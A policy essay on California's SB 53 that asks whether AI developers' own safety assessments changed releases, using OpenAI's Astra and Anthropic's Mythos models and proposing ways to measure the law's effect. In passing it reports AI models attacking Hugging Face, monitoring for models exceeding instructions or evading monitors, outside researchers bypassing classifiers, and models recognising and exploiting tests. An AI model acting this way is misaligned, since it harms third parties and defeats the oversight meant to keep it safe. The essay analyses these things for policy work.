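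SB 53's special protection against retaliation covers only certain safety staff. Winshell writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. Other employees have some protection under California's general labour law if they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law. That helps an engineer who sees a colleague falsify a published test result, but it may not help one who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed its framework exactly.

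Protection from dismissal may also not be enough to persuade someone to speak up, because staff at AI companies often hold shares worth far more than their salaries. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

Rewards, which SB 53 does not offer, could make employees more willing to report violations. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and 14% in industries where such rewards were not available.

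## Whether self-assessment has changed what AI developers release

Developers' own assessments have changed some releases. In 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model and added safeguards after tests suggested it could carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public over similar abilities. Neither company said a law had required its decision, and Anthropic said its own safety policy hadn't required it either. We therefore have fairly good evidence that testing a model can change its release, but almost none that a legal duty to publish the results does. Researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of such a duty, even with a well-designed study, because there are so few developers.

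### OpenAI's Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra reached users four weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security controls |
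| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers |

Some of the changes clearly followed from the assessment. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring all internal use of the model with tools and applied its strictest security rules to that work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and says that many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems.

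The two-week training pause is harder to attribute. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: its models' attack on Hugging Face in July and the evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused the training after the attack to secure its systems. The dates also suggest that the attack prompted the pause. If the pause lasted a full two weeks and was over by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The assessment better explains the controls on Astra itself.

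The limits on users were also less new than they look. In one test, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of a software attack, while a version for vetted defenders completed 92%. But OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a lower cyber rating, showed nearly the same gap (5% and 90%). OpenAI would probably have restricted this kind of request whatever rating it gave Astra. A newer safeguard monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

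OpenAI deserves credit for rating Astra "Critical", because it could have argued for "High" and released the model sooner. The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, and it succeeded against both. However, the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the firm's seven hardest challenges.

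It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. Fortune describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls, although it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, just that it might be. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's announcements don't give its original planned release date, so we can't tell how much of the four weeks was a real delay.

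Commercial interests alone don't explain the pause well, since OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI could have published the high danger rating to advertise a powerful model without stopping any work. Political pressure more plausibly contributed. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several companies. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June. It promised to have government agencies test Astra, but didn't mention an order to delay it.

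SB 53 may have indirectly influenced OpenAI's decisions, because it makes it risky for a large developer to break its framework, and OpenAI was already facing public accusations that it had done so. But OpenAI justified the decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy first published in 2023, and didn't cite any law. It also left the risk tiers from its SB 53 framework out of Astra's system card. The voluntary policy and the alarm over Hugging Face would probably have led OpenAI to the same decisions without the law.

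OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, which had an internal report on the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested some of the abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but hadn't been able to finish testing Astra working as an agent. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might miss harmful behaviour or react too late. More generally, outside testing in 2026 led OpenAI to widen its internal monitoring.

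### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is the clearer case of a company withholding a model because of its own tests. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before wide internal use. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic then gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work, under Project Glasswing.

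Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, explains the company's decision to withhold the model. A footnote states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic summarised its findings under that policy, which is voluntary, in four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. None of these covers people using the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld the model despite judging catastrophic risk under the policy to be low.

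Anthropic's decision to hold the model back supports testing more than it supports frameworks. If the company had looked only for the dangers covered in its framework, it would have found no reason to do so, even if a law had required it to follow the framework exactly.

The limited release may have other explanations, since it suits a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone and can make a product seem more impressive. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme because of security concerns, and officials reportedly worried about computing power too. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). These reports appeared more than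 three weeks after the original decision, so they are better evidence that the government tried to keep the programme small than that it caused Anthropic to start it. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a while.

It gave them up for nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer and slightly more capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which has extra classifiers (small AI systems that detect risky requests). When they detect a request about cyberattacks, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and went only to trusted partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

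So Anthropic's assessment delayed the public release of a model of this kind and then changed what the public could do with it. Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as the older model that stood in for it. Competition and a possible share sale may have made Anthropic more eager to find a safe way to release the model, but they don't explain why the company blocked one of its most valuable skills.

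Three days after the launch, the government overruled Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5 was ready. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of the safeguards. They barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, call this the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point.

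Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that much weaker models could reproduce the one attack demonstrated with it. It also said the new classifier would block harmless requests more often. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the flaw, but if it is right, the intervention changed the product much more than it reduced the danger. The government forced the change through export controls, which don't depend on a developer publishing anything.

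### When a threshold moves and the release goes ahead

OpenAI originally said that it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it revised its framework to allow the release of a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and to consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model, as Fortune (2025) reported. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it might not have prevented Astra's release. But the revision made it easier to release a model with Astra's abilities. OpenAI began revising the framework again in August 2026, while Astra was still awaiting release.

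A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it can "significantly help" groups such as a moderately funded team of experts make weapons that could kill far more people than past catastrophes did. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they made experts more productive in general. It said it had meant help closer to constant access to a world-leading scientist, and that it would probably rewrite the threshold.

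That interpretation is sensible, since a good search engine also makes experts more productive. But in June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still judged that the model was below the threshold. It admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The public version had biology classifiers anyway, so a different judgement might not have changed much for most users. It could have mattered more for the partners who received Mythos 5 with some safeguards removed.

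Revisions can make a threshold stricter. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for the risk of AI sabotage, it said the new version would probably cover several of its older models, so more models would need an assessment of that risk.

Two companies can also reach different conclusions about similar dangers. In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right about their own systems, but neither had to meet a common standard.

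These cases fit a wider pattern that began before SB 53 took effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is some of the best evidence for voluntary self-assessment, because more than one company responded to the same kind of result. All of them still released their models, so the main effect was on the safeguards.

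In the February 2026 report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judge the effectiveness of safety frameworks to be uncertain. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The report predates the Mythos and Astra decisions, which strengthen the case that assessments can matter. However, the two companies that made those decisions chose which details to publish.

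### How to measure the effect of a mandate

To measure the law's effect, researchers would first need an outcome to count, such as the share of new models that a developer delays, restricts or gives extra safeguards because of its own tests. They could then make three comparisons, each with a serious weakness.

Simply comparing releases before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, can't show whether the law changed what developers release. Suppose developers restrict every model that reaches a danger threshold, with or without a law. If two out of ten new models reached the threshold in 2025 and six out of ten did in 2026, the share of restricted models would rise from 20% to 60%, even though the law had no effect.

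Researchers could correct for this by comparing models with similar test scores, but developers replace tests as models outgrow them. For Astra, OpenAI retired both of the tests it had used to identify "High" cyber ability. The law may also have affected developers before January, because they knew about it months in advance, and Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025. The federal restrictions in June, the attack on Hugging Face in July and the start of European enforcement in August could each have made developers more careful too.

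A better design would add a comparison group, and SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold provides one. Researchers could compare the change among large developers with the change among smaller ones:

effect of the law = (large after − large before) − (small after − small before)

If large developers went from restricting 20% of their models to 60%, and small ones from 10% to 20%, the estimated effect would be 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. They probably wouldn't have, because the largest companies tend to build the most capable models and so reach dangerous levels first. Companies just above and just below $500 million would be more alike, but perhaps hardly any of them train models big enough for the law to cover. The smaller ones also have some duties under SB 53, and one that expects to pass $500 million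 next year has a reason to prepare now.

The small number of developers would be a problem even if a government could assign the duty at random. If it assigned the duty to three of six developers, there would be 20 ways to choose those three. If three developers became more careful for unrelated reasons, there would be a one in 20 chance that they were exactly the three with the duty. So the clearest possible result would only just meet the usual standard for statistical evidence, and a result with one exception would not meet it.

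The third comparison is between Illinois, where annual audits start in 2028, and states without them. Developers usually release the same model across the country, so if an Illinois auditor finds a weak safeguard and the company fixes it, Californians benefit too, and comparing the two states would show no difference. Researchers could instead compare audited developers with foreign ones that have no customers in Illinois, but those companies would differ in many other ways.

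Studying individual decisions might be more useful. Before running its final safety tests, a developer could record its planned release date, safeguards and customers, and give an auditor a sealed copy. The auditor could later compare the plan with what happened. For Astra, such a record would have shown how long the release was delayed and which limits OpenAI had already planned. The comparison would measure the effect of the assessment, but not the effect of the law that required it.

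A state could better estimate the effect of review by randomly choosing which models receive an extra independent check before release, similar to the Gujarat experiment. Randomizing models rather than developers would give a larger sample, because there are more models. But a company might apply what it learned from one check to all its models, which would hide part of the benefit. Officials would also need to exempt models from the random selection if skipping the check would be too dangerous.

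### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 could reply that it is too early to count changed releases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the law is meant first to produce evidence for later rules. If they are right, it could succeed even if no developer has yet changed a release because of it.

That is a fair defence, but it means judging the law by whether it gives lawmakers useful information they wouldn't otherwise have. The Astra and Mythos documents are useful. They show, for example, that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still training and testing a model, which is a good reason to regulate internal use. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards long before SB 53 and would probably have published much of this anyway. The law may do more to keep them publishing when the results are embarrassing, or to get similar information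 from less open companies.

Much of the information available only through the law, such as the summaries of internal risks, is still not public. The law also may not have covered the most informative incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face.

Lawmakers will also need to compare developers, which is difficult when OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds and both keep revising them. California could ask every large developer to report a few results in the same form, such as how often outside testers got past the safeguards, while letting each company decide how to make its models safe.
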